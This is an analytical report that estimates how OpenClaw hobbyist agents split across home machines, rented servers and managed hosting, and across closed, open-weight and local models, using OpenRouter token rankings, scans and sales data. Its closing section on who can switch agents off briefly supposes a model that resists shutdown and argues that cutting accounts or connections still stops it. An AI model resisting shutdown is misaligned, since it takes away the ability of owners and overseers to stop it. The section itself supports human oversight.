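OpenRouter calls any program that sends it requests an app. According to OpenRouter's *App attribution*, it recognises an app by a web address in the request's header, the technical information that travels with the text. A program that leaves the address out gets no page and doesn't appear in the rankings. According to OpenClaw's *OpenRouter*, OpenClaw adds its own address and name to everything it sends to OpenRouter, so owners don't need to set this up. OpenClaw's entry therefore combines hobbyists' agents with those that companies run. If an owner sends the requests through another proxy first, OpenClaw leaves these details out.

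For each app, OpenRouter gives the total number of tokens, a daily rank and the most-used models. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* ranks 20 models by the tokens they processed for the app over the previous 30 days. OpenClaw's total must also cover a recent period, because it fell from 6.95 trillion tokens in late May to 4.65 trillion in early September, and an all-time total can't fall. OpenRouter doesn't publish how many people or agents used these tokens, or what they paid.

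### OpenClaw's models in early December

OpenRouter's page on OpenClaw put its total in early December at 10.5 trillion tokens. The ten leading models account for 8.5 trillion of them:

| Model | Tokens | Share of the ten | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 Preview | 3.03 trillion | 35.6% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 1.54 trillion | 18.1% | Yes, as a revision of V4.1 Flash |
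| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1.41 trillion | 16.6% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 965 billion | 11.3% | Yes |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 523 billion | 6.1% | Probably |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 347 billion | 4.1% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 216 billion | 2.5% | Yes, as a revision of V4 Flash |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 | 187 billion | 2.2% | Yes |
| GLM 5.3 | 164 billion | 1.9% | Probably |
| GPT-6 Luna | 125 billion | 1.5% | No |

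The only model on the list known to be closed is GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model. The two entries marked "probably" are models from Z.ai, which released earlier GLM models openly. Even if both are closed, open-weight models would have about 90 percent of the tokens. These models are still hosted, though. Step 5 Preview, for example, has about 600 billion parameters, which would take about 300 GB at 4 bits each, so almost no hobbyist could run it at home.

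The remaining 2 trillion tokens are spread over 494 other models. Each had fewer than GPT-6 Luna's 125 billion, so Claude models could be among them, but none could have had a large share.

OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, which covers all the router's customers, marks only Nemotron 3 Ultra among these ten as free, so free access doesn't explain the December ranking. OpenRouter's *Step 5 Preview* lists the first-place model at $1 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash cost $0.075 and $0.30 in November. A low price therefore doesn't explain first place either.

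Step 5 Preview's usage is also unusually erratic for a first-place model. StepFun, the Chinese company that makes it, launched it on OpenRouter on 8 October. By the time the company released the weights a week later, the model had processed about 18.8 trillion tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter周榜全球第二，这个国产模型终于开源了* (2026). Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) shows that StepFun's daily total on the router reached 3.7 trillion tokens on 14 October and was below 3 billion three days later. By early November it was back above 1 trillion. On 25 November it fell to 2.4 billion, though it was above 480 billion on the days before and after.

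Thousands of unconnected owners wouldn't all stop using the model for one day and return the next. StepFun was the only company serving it on OpenRouter, so an outage there could explain the drop, or Vantage may be missing data. A few very large customers could also produce this pattern. If they did, the top spot on OpenClaw's list would mostly reflect the decisions of a handful of people.

Swings in the use of Step 5 Preview also explain the recent fall in OpenClaw's total. In mid-November, OpenRouter reported 13.6 trillion tokens for OpenClaw, of which 6.29 trillion went to Step 5 Preview. By early December both figures had fallen by a little over 3 trillion, while use of all other models had risen from 7.3 to 7.5 trillion. Excluding Step 5 Preview, DeepSeek's four entries account for just over half of the tokens in the top ten.

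### From Claude to cheaper models

At the end of January, OpenClaw's documentation used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its example model for OpenRouter. The current set-up selects "openrouter/auto", which lets OpenRouter choose a model for each request, and the two named alternatives are Kimi models. Some owners therefore never choose a model, so part of the ranking reflects OpenRouter's choices.

Claude was still prominent in May. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was third on OpenRouter's list for that month and Opus 4.6 was fifth, with Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 lower down. The four together processed 1.81 trillion of the 7.85 trillion tokens on the list, or 23 percent. Google's three Gemini models processed another 12 percent.

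By November, three Claude models remained in the top 20, the highest in thirteenth place. They accounted for 235 billion of 11.9 trillion tokens, or 2 percent, and Google's share had fallen below 1 percent. Claude's share shrank both because other models grew and because OpenClaw's use of the Claude models on these lists fell by 87 percent in about six months.

Claude's decline on OpenRouter as a whole was temporary. In late September only one Claude model was in the router's top 20, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (2026). By early December, Claude Opus 5.5 was the fourth most used model on the router, with 9.8 trillion tokens in a week. OpenClaw users had not returned to Claude as the router's other customers had.

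Free trials make any single snapshot less reliable. In May, three models in OpenClaw's top 20 were marked as free, and they had 17 percent of the tokens. In August, an unnamed developer put a model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter at no charge. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026) reports that it tied for first place within three days and accounted for nearly 60 percent of the router's growth that week. Developers aim such offers at agent owners in particular. StepFun's *Pricing Details* advertised a free version of an earlier model, Step 3.5 Flash, with the words "Upgrade your agent here". Some of the movement between models therefore comes from owners following the latest offer, and they may leave when it ends.

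### Hermes Agent's models

Hermes Agent, the rival program from Nous Research, now sends far more tokens through OpenRouter than OpenClaw does:

| Date in 2026 | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 6.25 trillion | 9.9 trillion |
| Early September | 4.65 trillion | 49.9 trillion |
| Mid-November | 13.6 trillion | 54.4 trillion |

The May figures come from Captain Jack Smith (2026), in *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?*, and the later ones from OpenRouter's *Hermes Agent* and its page on OpenClaw. Hermes Agent overtook OpenClaw in under two months. In early April, OpenClaw was using 822 billion tokens a day and Hermes Agent 64 billion, according to Claw Times. By 26 May, OpenClaw was using 154 billion a day and Hermes Agent 629 billion.

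In May, Hermes Agent's five leading models were all inexpensive and came from Xiaomi, MiniMax, NVIDIA, StepFun and Tencent, according to SuanNi's *Hermes Agent Overtakes OpenClaw to Lead Global Token Consumption*. In mid-November, three DeepSeek models accounted for 57 percent of the tokens used by the program's top ten models. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 were in the last two places, with a combined 7.7 percent.

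OpenClaw and Hermes Agent both rely mostly on cheap models from Chinese companies, but Step 5 Preview had 46 percent of OpenClaw's tokens in mid-November and only 3 percent of Hermes Agent's. If hobbyists in general had preferred it, its share in Hermes Agent would probably have been much higher. The preference for DeepSeek is better supported because it appears in both programs.

Hermes Agent's larger total doesn't mean it has more owners, because it also uses more tokens per request. CodeSOTA's *Hermes Agent* (2026), a page on a site that analyses OpenRouter's figures, gives 41.3 trillion tokens and 422 million requests in August, or about 98,000 tokens per request. CodeSOTA's numbers for OpenClaw work out at 58,000, so an owner making the same number of requests would use 1.7 times as many tokens with Hermes Agent. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* mentions user complaints that Hermes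 Agent is less efficient with tokens.

### Why tokens, money and agents give different rankings

Suppose that one owner has an agent writing software around the clock on MiniMax M2.7, and that 60 owners have agents that send reminders and sort mail using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first agent uses 2 billion tokens a month and the others use 10 million each. At the prices OpenRouter listed in May, the result is:

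| Unit | One heavy owner, MiniMax M2.7 | 60 light owners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 60 | 2% |
| Tokens | 2 billion | 600 million | 77% |
| Cost | $719 | $2,275 | 24% |

A ranking by tokens would put MiniMax far ahead, although 60 of the 61 owners chose Claude. The example is invented, but usage this heavy is realistic. Two billion tokens a month is about 1,150 requests a day at OpenClaw's average request size, and a coding agent running nonstop can make that many.

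The costs in the table include an assumption about the proportion of input, which is much cheaper than output. Claw Times cites an analysis that found that input made up 93.4 percent of the tokens in OpenRouter's programming category. An approximate bill for any model is therefore:

cost = tokens × (0.934 × input price + 0.066 × output price)

Applied to OpenClaw's May list, this changes the order almost completely:

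| Model | Tokens | Rank by tokens | Estimated cost | Rank by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 Turbo | 885 billion | 1 | $1.2 million | 4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 859 billion | 2 | $0.3 million | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 827 billion | 3 | $3.1 million | 2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (free) | 755 billion | 4 | $0 | Joint last |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 560 billion | 5 | $3.5 million | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 253 billion | 12 | $1.6 million | 3 |

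The four Claude models accounted for 23 percent of the tokens on the list and 77 percent of the estimated cost. Prompt caching would make the real bills lower, probably by different amounts for different models, but it should not close a gap this wide.

CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* found a similar gap across 30 apps in April. Anthropic's models accounted for 17 percent of the tokens and 62 percent of the spending. CodeSOTA assumed that 28 percent of tokens were output. That is probably far too high for agents, which would inflate the dollar figures more than the shares.

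By the same calculation, Step 5 Preview alone would have cost OpenClaw's owners $6.9 million in November, or 86 percent of the total for the top 20 models. The other 19 together come to about $1.1 million. Even if nine-tenths of the input came from the cache at StepFun's discounted rate of $0.05, the bill for Step 5 Preview would be about $2 million. Hobbyists who had left Claude to save money are unlikely to have spent this much on one model. It seems more likely that much of the usage came from businesses that run OpenClaw or was covered by credits that StepFun gave away.

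Among the other 19 models in November, Claude had 4 percent of the tokens and 43 percent of the estimated cost. The estimate uses the half-price batch rates that the list gives for Claude, so its real share of spending was probably higher.

Request counts are a slightly better guide to the number of agents than tokens or money. In August, CodeSOTA recorded 2.4 million requests from OpenClaw. It labels the period as 30 days, but the 140 billion tokens it lists match a single day, since OpenRouter's 30-day total shortly afterwards was 4.65 trillion. An agent with the default heartbeat makes at least 48 requests a day, so 2.4 million requests in a day could come from 50,000 agents that did nothing except wake up. The true number would be lower if many agents also do work, and higher if many owners have turned the heartbeat off or left its checklist empty. The 50,000 figure is therefore an order-of-magnitude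 estimate at best.

### Requests that OpenRouter never receives

Even if several times 50,000 agents used OpenRouter, they would be a minority of the estimated total, which is 120,000 to 500,000 for rented servers alone. Some of the other agents have stopped running, but many must use models in ways that OpenRouter can't record.

The simplest way to connect an agent to a hosted model is to paste in an API key from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. OpenClaw supports direct connections to Anthropic as a standard option, according to StackCompass' *OpenClaw docs*. Owners who want only one company's models have little reason to use a router such as OpenRouter, which charges a fee of about 5 percent, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). No public ranking covers agent programs' direct requests to the three companies, so the number of owners who connect this way is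 unknown. Owners can choose any of these providers at set-up, and that gives no reason to expect most of them to pick OpenRouter.

Subscription logins are the second category missing from router data. OpenClaw can reuse a Claude login that already exists on the host, and it also accepts OpenAI's Codex login. Neither sends tokens through OpenRouter. Nerdbot's *OpenClaw API Cost* (2026) states that the owners of more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw had to start paying by usage when Anthropic limited subscriptions in April. That figure may not count subscribers, because SecurityScorecard gave the same number in February for copies exposed to the internet, and a scan can't detect how an owner pays. A better hint that subscription logins are common is that OpenClaw's developers gave Anthropic logins a longer default heartbeat interval, which they probably wouldn't have done for a rare arrangement.

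Among the groups of agents missing from OpenRouter's data, only those on Chinese platforms have a published number of users. If half of Tencent's 100,000 OpenClaw users chose Tencent's own plan for hosted models, 50,000 agents would be missing. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that the router processed in one week of November. That share can't replace a count of users on Chinese platforms, because it shows where the models come from rather than where the agents' owners live.

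Other companies also host the same open-weight models. NVIDIA offers Step 5 Preview on a free service, and NVIDIA's *Stepfun ai* (2026) shows 22 million requests in 30 days. If those requests were as long as OpenClaw's average request, they would total about 1.3 trillion tokens, compared with the 3 trillion that OpenClaw sent to the model through OpenRouter. Many of the requests must come from other programs, but even for the leading model, OpenRouter's data show only part of the use.

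An owner can also run a personal proxy, following the instructions in LiteLLM's *OpenClaw Integration*. Requests that pass through it to OpenRouter would not carry OpenClaw's name. Use of local models, like the one in Ubuntu's *Use inference snaps in OpenClaw*, does not appear in router data.

The OpenRouter figures cover only a small part of what agents use because they leave out all of these categories. Direct keys and subscriptions would add mostly closed models, while Chinese platforms would add mostly open-weight models and the local models would all be open-weight.

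### Did owners leave Claude, or only OpenRouter?

Many people read the rankings as proof that hobbyists have moved to cheap open-weight models. Claude's fall from 23 percent to 2 percent on OpenClaw's list is strong evidence for this. The router attracted price-conscious customers in both May and November, and if the kind of customer didn't change, their bias can't explain the fall. Sacra also reports that developers were replacing expensive models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks, and that Chinese open models rose from about 2 percent of OpenRouter's use in mid-2025 to more than 50 percent a year later. Forrester's analyst, for example, switched from Claude to Kimi.

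The other reading is that OpenRouter mostly shows what price-conscious owners do, while people who want the strongest models go directly to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Tunguz found that open-weight models had 69 percent of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classified as open or closed in mid-2026, but still describes them as a fraction of AI use overall. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one setting, so people who like to switch are more likely to use it. The mix of customers may also have changed during the year. An owner who left OpenRouter to use Claude through an Anthropic key would lower Claude's count on the list, as would one who switched from Claude to DeepSeek.

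Comparing the two programs suggests that Claude use fell less than OpenClaw's list implies. In November, Hermes Agent's owners sent 1.31 trillion tokens to Claude Opus 5.5, about twelve times as many as OpenClaw's owners did. OpenClaw's list shows 235 billion tokens sent to Claude that month, so the two programs together sent at least 1.54 trillion, not far below the 1.81 trillion that OpenClaw alone sent in May. Hermes Agent's Claude use in May is unknown, so the combined total may still have fallen a good deal. But some owners who seem to have stopped using Claude may have switched from OpenClaw to Hermes Agent and kept using Claude there.

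Both readings are probably partly right. Owners who use OpenRouter did shift most of their tokens to cheap open-weight models during 2026, and the shift is too large and too consistent across two programs to be explained by one promotion. But this doesn't show that most agents run on such models. Claude accounted for 2 percent of OpenClaw's tokens in November, but the share of OpenClaw owners on OpenRouter who used it could be much larger, since a light user of Claude uses far fewer tokens than an agent that writes code all night. The share could be larger still among owners who never use a router.

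## Combining the evidence into an estimate of the mix

Scans and sales reports are evidence about hosts, and router data are evidence about model sources. Nothing published so far covers both, so filling the grid means combining the two kinds of evidence. The figures available in late 2026 suggest that at least three-quarters of agents call a hosted model. They aren't enough to tell whether most agents run in homes, or whether closed models are used more than open-weight ones.

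### Deciding what to count

The estimate below counts active OpenClaw gateways belonging to individuals worldwide as of September 2026. September is a compromise, because the scans mostly date from the first half of the year, Apple's sales figures run to the end of September, and the router lists come from May, November and December. The estimate excludes Hermes Agent because the scans cover only OpenClaw.

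A gateway counts as active if it has called a model in the past 30 days. An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation describes a similar rule for counting installed skills, with a limit of 120 days. That limit is too long for a program whose popularity rose and fell within months, since an owner who stopped using it in June would still count in September.

### Hosts

The earlier estimates put 120,000 to 500,000 agents on rented servers and 49,000 to 1.4 million on newly bought Macs. The geometric means are about 245,000 and 260,000. Adding a guess of 40,000 for old laptops, Raspberry Pis and Macs that people already owned gives 300,000 home agents, which would be 55 percent of the total.

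The 40,000 figure could easily be too low. In *You Don't Need a Mac Mini to Run OpenClaw*, an agent called Manifold describes checking email every 30 minutes and making phone calls from a $379 mini PC with 8 GB of memory, using hosted models. This is an anecdote, and the agent's own account, but if such machines were as common as new Macs, the home share would be 68 percent.

The extremes of the two ranges put the share of agents running at home anywhere from 9 to 92 percent. Correcting for the agents that scans miss narrows this to 46 to 68 percent, if a rented agent is 20 to 50 times as visible to scans as a home one. The low and high cases below use 40 and 70 percent.

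The remaining 45 percent covers both VPSs and managed hosting, since both run in data centres. Splitting it into 35 percent for VPSs and 10 percent for managed hosting is pure judgement, because neither the scans nor the hosting companies' announcements separate the two.

### Model sources

No source measures the share of agents with a local model. The central case assumes 15 percent, and the hardware surveys provide a test of that figure further on. The other 85 percent use hosted models, and they fall into three groups:

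| How the agent reaches a hosted model | Share of hosted-model agents | Closed models' share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 11% | 25% |
| Other routes, owner in China | 25% | 10% |
| Other routes, owner elsewhere | 64% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 53% |

The 11 percent comes from the rough figure of 50,000 OpenClaw agents on OpenRouter. The 25 percent share of agents for closed models is a guess, and those models had very few of the tokens on OpenRouter's December list. The size of the Chinese group is based on the assumption that China has 30 percent of agents on rented servers, as in Bitsight's later count, and 20 percent of home agents that use hosted models.

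The largest group affects the estimate most, and it is also the least understood. If 75 percent of its members use closed models, 45 percent of all agents run on closed models and 40 percent on open-weight hosted models. If the share is 50 percent, those figures become 32 and 53 percent, and if it is 90 percent, they become 53 and 32 percent. Which kind of model is more common therefore depends almost entirely on the guess for this group.

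### Filling the grid

Memory limits rule out some cells of the grid. A 4 GB server can't hold a useful model, and managed services generally supply a hosted one, so nearly all local models must be in homes. A few may run on a VPS. Xu and colleagues found that cloud and hosting companies had 57 percent of the exposed Ollama addresses they could classify by name. Applying that share to the 16,059 addresses live on the last day of their study gives about 9,100 servers. Even if all of them served hobbyists' agents, they would be under 2 percent of the total. Servers with closed ports would add to this, but the VPS cell is rounded to zero in the grid.

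With all the local models at home, the home row has 55 − 15 = 40 percent left for hosted ones. The last step divides each row's hosted agents between closed and open-weight models in the overall ratio of 45 to 40:

| Host | Closed hosted | Open-weight hosted | Local | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 21% | 19% | 15% | 55% |
| VPS | 19% | 16% | 0% | 35% |
| Managed hosting | 5% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
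| Total | 45% | 40% | 15% | 100% |

The rows and columns add up, but this is only weak evidence for the individual cells. The totals would be the same if no home agent used a closed model, because the 45 percent of agents on rented servers could account for all the closed ones. They would also be the same if all the home agents with hosted models (40 percent) used closed ones. The estimate that 21 percent are home agents using closed models depends on the assumption of equal ratios. Allowing for China's preference for open-weight models, on the assumptions above, raises it to 22 percent. A difference in preferences between Mac owners and people who rent servers could change it much more.

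### Checking the local share against real machines

If 15 percent of all agents use local models and all of those agents are at home, then 15 ÷ 55, or 27 percent, of home agents need a computer that can run a model. That computer doesn't have to be the host, since a Mac mini can run the gateway while a gaming PC runs the model.

The Hugging Face survey allows this. Between 4 and 77 percent of the machines in its top 100 set-ups had enough memory. But people who own a capable machine don't always use it for their agent, so the share of capable machines has to be larger than 27 percent:

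capable share needed = local share of home agents ÷ share of capable owners who use a local model

If half of the people with capable machines use a local model, 55 percent of home agents would have to run on capable machines. That seems too high for OpenClaw owners, many of whom bought a Mac mini as a simple gateway. It would be plausible only if their hardware were as good as that of the best-equipped local-model enthusiasts.

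Macs also need more memory than graphics cards do. In April, Brodsky tried a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Mac mini with 24 GB of memory (*Going Local*, 2026). The 15 GB of weights loaded, and short tests worked. But when OpenClaw sent its real prompt of 11,794 tokens, the server ran out of memory after reading 6,144. Brodsky concluded that a 27-billion-parameter model with full context needs 48 GB or more on a Mac. Newer models with smaller caches may need less.

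A local share of 5 to 10 percent fits the hardware better than 15 percent. At 10 percent, 18 percent of home agents would use a local model. If half of the people with capable machines ran local models, 36 percent of home agents would need to be on capable machines.

### A low and a high case

The low case has few home agents and few local models, and the high case has many of both. The table gives every input:

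| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at home | 40% | 55% | 70% | Evidence for the wide range, judgement for these values |
| Agents on managed hosting | 15% | 10% | 5% | Judgement |
| Agents with a local model | 5% | 15% | 25% | Judgement, limited by hardware evidence |
| Closed share, other routes outside China | 90% | 75% | 50% | Judgement |
| Closed share on OpenRouter | 25% | 25% | 25% | Judgement, informed by router data |
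| Closed share, other routes in China | 10% | 10% | 10% | Judgement |
| Sizes of the three hosted groups | 11, 25, 64% | Same | Same | Evidence and judgement mixed |
| Local models outside homes | 0% | 0% | 0% | Evidence from memory arithmetic |
| Same closed-to-open ratio on every host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Judgement |

The same steps then give three versions of the grid, rounded so that the totals agree:

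| Host and model source | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, closed hosted | 22% | 21% | 17% |
| Home, open-weight hosted | 13% | 19% | 28% |
| Home, local | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| VPS, closed hosted | 28% | 19% | 9% |
| VPS, open-weight hosted | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| Managed, closed hosted | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Managed, open-weight hosted | 5% | 5% | 3% |

Hosted models run 95, 85 and 75 percent of agents in the three cases. For local models to reach half, even with 70 percent of agents at home, 71 percent of those home agents would have to use a local model. The hardware surveys barely allow that many capable machines, and nearly every owner of one would have to run a local model on it. The high case for local models is already somewhat implausible, because if half of the owners of capable machines run local models, 71 percent of home agents would need to be on such machines.

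Home agents that use a hosted model also outnumber those that use a local one in every case, by 35 to 5, 40 to 15 and 45 to 25. So if all we know about an agent is that it runs on a home computer, its model probably runs elsewhere.

Most other statements about the mix are false in at least one case. A majority of agents run at home in two of the three cases, and this depends on how many home agents scans miss. Closed models lead in the low and central cases but trail far behind in the high one. The most common combination is a VPS with a closed model in the low case, a home computer with a closed model in the central case, and a home computer with a hosted open-weight model in the high case, so there is no typical agent. Agents that run on a VPS with an open-weight model make up nearly the same share of all agents in each case, but only by coincidence, because the high case has fewer VPSs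 and more open-weight models and the two changes cancel out.

### Agents with more than one model

The grid gives each agent one model source, but many agents have several. After the tests on the 24 GB Mac mini, Brodsky kept Claude Sonnet for main sessions and the small Qwen3 8B as a backup, and judged local models suitable for short scheduled checks. Winstand, in *I read the r/openclaw Mac thread*, describes the same division, with a hosted model for heavy work and a local one for private tasks or emergencies. The article promotes a company that sells flat-rate access to hosted models, so it is poor evidence of how common the pattern is. But OpenClaw's documentation recommends a strong model for high-stakes work and a cheaper one for routine chat, and *The era of the single default model is over* (2026), a practitioner's post from April, argues that agents increasingly benefit from routing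 between models.

An agent like Brodsky's can look mostly local or mostly hosted, depending on whether the mix is measured in requests or tokens. Suppose a local model handles the 48 daily heartbeats, at 4,000 tokens each, and the owner's tasks cause 20 requests a day to Claude, at OpenClaw's average of 58,000 tokens each. The local model then handles 71 percent of the requests and 14 percent of the tokens.

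The simplest rule is to classify an agent by the model that normally answers its owner's messages and record backups separately. The choice of rule can change the estimate as much as the difference between two cases. If a tenth of all agents had a hosted main model and a local backup, counting any use of a local model would raise the central estimate from 15 percent to 25 percent. It would also weaken the memory test, because a backup model can be small enough to run on a 16 GB computer.

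Fallback lists cause a similar problem. According to OpenClaw's *Model failover*, if the primary model fails with an error that switching models could fix, the program tries the next model on the owner's list for that turn. It normally returns to the primary on the next turn, but can keep using the substitute for a while after a rate limit. Each agent and each scheduled job can have its own list. If the owner has picked a different model for a conversation and it fails, OpenClaw reports the failure instead of switching.

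Owners don't always notice these substitutions. In a post collected in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a user complains that OpenClaw "silently falls through to the next model in your fallback chain" when a reply comes back empty. OpenClaw's status command can now show both the selected model and the one that answered, but an owner answering a poll from memory will probably name the selected one. Router data have the opposite bias because they include every substitute that handled a request.

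Model sources also change over time. In another post from the same collection, an owner who got tired of paying for tokens describes moving everything to local models. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* explains how to replace a closed model with a hosted open-weight model or a local one. An estimate made just before a price change or a new restriction can be wrong a month later, even if every agent still runs on the same machine.

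### Owners with several agents

MrClaw207's *My OpenClaw Setup in 2026* describes a main agent, a research subagent and a separate agent for code. The Openclaw Newsletter mentions a developer with nine assistants. By contrast, one post in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* describes a single assistant that serves an immediate family.

A few enthusiasts could skew a count of assistants. If 5 percent of owners had nine each and everyone else had one, that 5 percent would own 32 percent of the assistants. Counting gateways instead avoids most of this problem and matches what scans find. The assistants on one gateway may use different models, though, so for model sources it again makes sense to count only the model behind the main assistant.

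### Installs that are no longer active

OpenClaw's popularity fell in the middle of 2026, so many of the agents set up in spring have probably stopped. Xiong and Zhang (*After the Party*, 2026) studied the project's code and ClawHub, its public registry of skills. New issues and proposed code changes peaked in March, and monthly code commits fell from 16,832 in May to 7,124 in June. Of the skills listed in June, 63 percent dated from March and April.

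Measures of public interest fell too. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) reports that visits to the project's GitHub page dropped from a peak of about 28.8 million to under 10 million by the end of August. New stars fell from 5,900 a day in February and March to about 800 a week, while Hermes Agent was gaining nearly 9,000 a week. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) attributes the decline there to difficult set-up and high token costs, and adds that the United States now has more OpenClaw instances than China.

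These figures show that fewer people were arriving, but a program can attract far fewer newcomers and still keep its existing users. Stars and visits provide little information about an agent that has been running on a shelf since February.

Cumulative totals have the opposite fault of overstating current use. Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang found in June, 97.5 percent were still listed in July, whether or not anyone maintained or used them. *Governance by Design* (2026) reports that more than 770,000 agents registered in about a week on Moltbook, the social network for agents, but only about 90,700, or 12 percent, were active over a three-week study period. Installing OpenClaw takes more effort than opening a Moltbook account, so a larger share of installs probably stay active, but no one has published the figure.

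The home estimate is more likely than the rented one to include agents that have stopped running. Owners who lose interest in a rented server have a reason to delete it, to stop the monthly bill, and a deleted server disappears from scans. A Mac mini stays in Apple's sales figures even if its owner now uses it for something else. If half of the 300,000 home agents have stopped and the rented figure is right, the home share falls from 55 to 38 percent, slightly below the low case.

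A forgotten agent can also count as active under the 30-day rule. If its checklist has something in it, the heartbeat keeps calling the model, and the provider keeps charging until the card expires or someone notices. Such agents should be counted when estimating what agents run on, but not when estimating how many people use them.

### The survey that would settle most of this

No published survey appears to ask owners about both their host and their model. The closest is *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026), which collected 436 valid questionnaires about attitudes to OpenClaw. A random sample of that size would give percentages accurate to about 5 points, far better than any estimate above. But this sample was not random. Respondents came from an online survey platform and AI communities, 42 percent were students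 and 59 percent had postgraduate degrees. People who had stopped using OpenClaw could also answer.

OpenClaw's developers collect some of the data needed to estimate the mix. The program's daily update check already sends the operating system and processor type, according to OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks*. Owners can choose to add anonymous statistics, including the names of the model providers they have configured. The developers write that without those reports, their only evidence would be "a handful of Discord anecdotes".

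Even many such reports would leave gaps. Linux could mean a rented server or an old PC, and a provider name such as OpenRouter doesn't show whether the model is open or closed. An agent with a hosted model and a local backup would list both providers, but not which one it mostly uses. The statistics are off by default, and OpenClaw's quick set-up doesn't ask about them, so the owners who turn them on will be an unusual group. The reports carry no identifier, which protects owners but makes it impossible to tell how long an install lasts. The developers have also written code for an anonymous daily count of installs, but haven't switched it on.

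Three questions would fill the grid:

1. How many OpenClaw gateways do you run that have answered a message or completed a scheduled job in the past 30 days? If none, when did you stop?
2. Where does the gateway you use most run: on a computer at home (which one, and with how much memory), on a server that you rent and manage, or on a service that runs it for you?
3. Send that agent the status command. Which model does it name, and do you reach that model on your own hardware, with a developer's API key, with a subscription login, through a router, or through your hosting company? Which models, if any, are backups?

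Asking owners for the model's name is better than asking whether it is "open" or "local", because owners may use those words differently and a researcher can classify the name. The first question identifies people who have stopped using an agent, whom a poll of current users would miss.

OpenClaw's update check offers a way to find people to survey. The server's reply can include a short note, which OpenClaw shows to the owner along with news of an update. A survey link in that note, sent to a random tenth of the copies that check, would reach both home computers and rented servers. It would miss owners who have turned off the check and customers of managed services who never see the notice, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't.

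### Mistakes in published estimates

Many published figures can be checked without any new data, because the common mistakes leave visible signs:

| Mistake | Sign that gives it away | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting downloads as agents | A weekly figure larger than any plausible total | 4.5 million new agents a week |
| Counting everyone who ever signed up | A total that never falls | Moltbook's 770,000 registrations |
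| Repeating a scan total without its definition | Two very different counts for the same weeks | 500,000 and 30,000 exposed copies |
| Treating exposed copies as all copies, or as customers | The number matches a scanner's count | 135,000 exposed copies reused as the number of owners who had to pay more |
| Treating token shares as agent shares | "Most used" with no unit | Step 5 Preview as hobbyists' favourite model |
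| Treating a home host as a local model | "Runs locally" beside a bill for API credits | Mac minis described as replacing the cloud |
| Multiplying host and model shares | Many small servers with local models | 35% × 15% = 5% of agents |
| Combining different dates | A spring scan beside an autumn model ranking | China's share in March with models from November |

The figure of 4.5 million comes from OpenClaw's mid-2026 announcement of its Foundation, which refers to that many "new claws being born every week". Five weeks at that rate would produce 22.5 million agents, about as many as the Macs that Apple sold in nine months. The figure is probably a count of package downloads from npm, the registry that supplies the program to many owners. But Huxiu reports that those downloads peaked at just over 1.5 million a week in March and had since fallen to their level before the boom, so the two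 sources disagree even if the 4.5 million is a count of downloads.

Frequent updates alone can inflate download counts. Huxiu reports 106 stable releases in 230 days, or about 3.2 a week. If every install downloaded every release, 465,000 installs would produce 1.5 million downloads a week with no new owners. Automated systems add more downloads. Amplifying's *npm downloads* shows that daily installs of OpenAI's Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for a week in May, then fell straight back. npm's *numeric precision matters* warns that download counts are not user counts. *Governance by Design* nevertheless cites an estimate of more than 2 million monthly active OpenClaw users based on GitHub traffic and package downloads.

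Counting distinct downloaders is better than counting downloads, but it still misses users. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 15,682 distinct accounts or machines downloaded 161,210 copies of its skill library from GitHub in two weeks, so the raw count overstated the number of downloaders about tenfold. The paper assumes that every user has the same probability of downloading on any given day, and estimates that fewer than half of all users appear in two weeks of data. It notes that this assumption is weak, since a build server may download the library every day and a person only once.

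Li and colleagues give both exposure counts for the same reporting window. The smaller one covers copies with material security risks. It may be a subset of the larger, or the two may come from scanners with different methods, and a reader can't tell which. The choice of starting count changes the resulting estimate almost seventeenfold.

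## Judging who could switch these agents off

Shutoff leverage is the ability of someone other than the owner to stop an agent by withdrawing something it needs. Who has it depends on what the agents run on. In the central estimate, the companies that run language models could stop 85 percent of hobbyist agents without asking the agents' owners, at least for a while, and only the owners could stop the other 15 percent.

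Closing an agent's accounts or cutting its connections stops it even if its model resists shutdown. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) points out that a model only produces text, and the program around it has to turn that text into action. That program is ordinary software, so it can be stopped whatever the model writes.

### Taking away the model or the host

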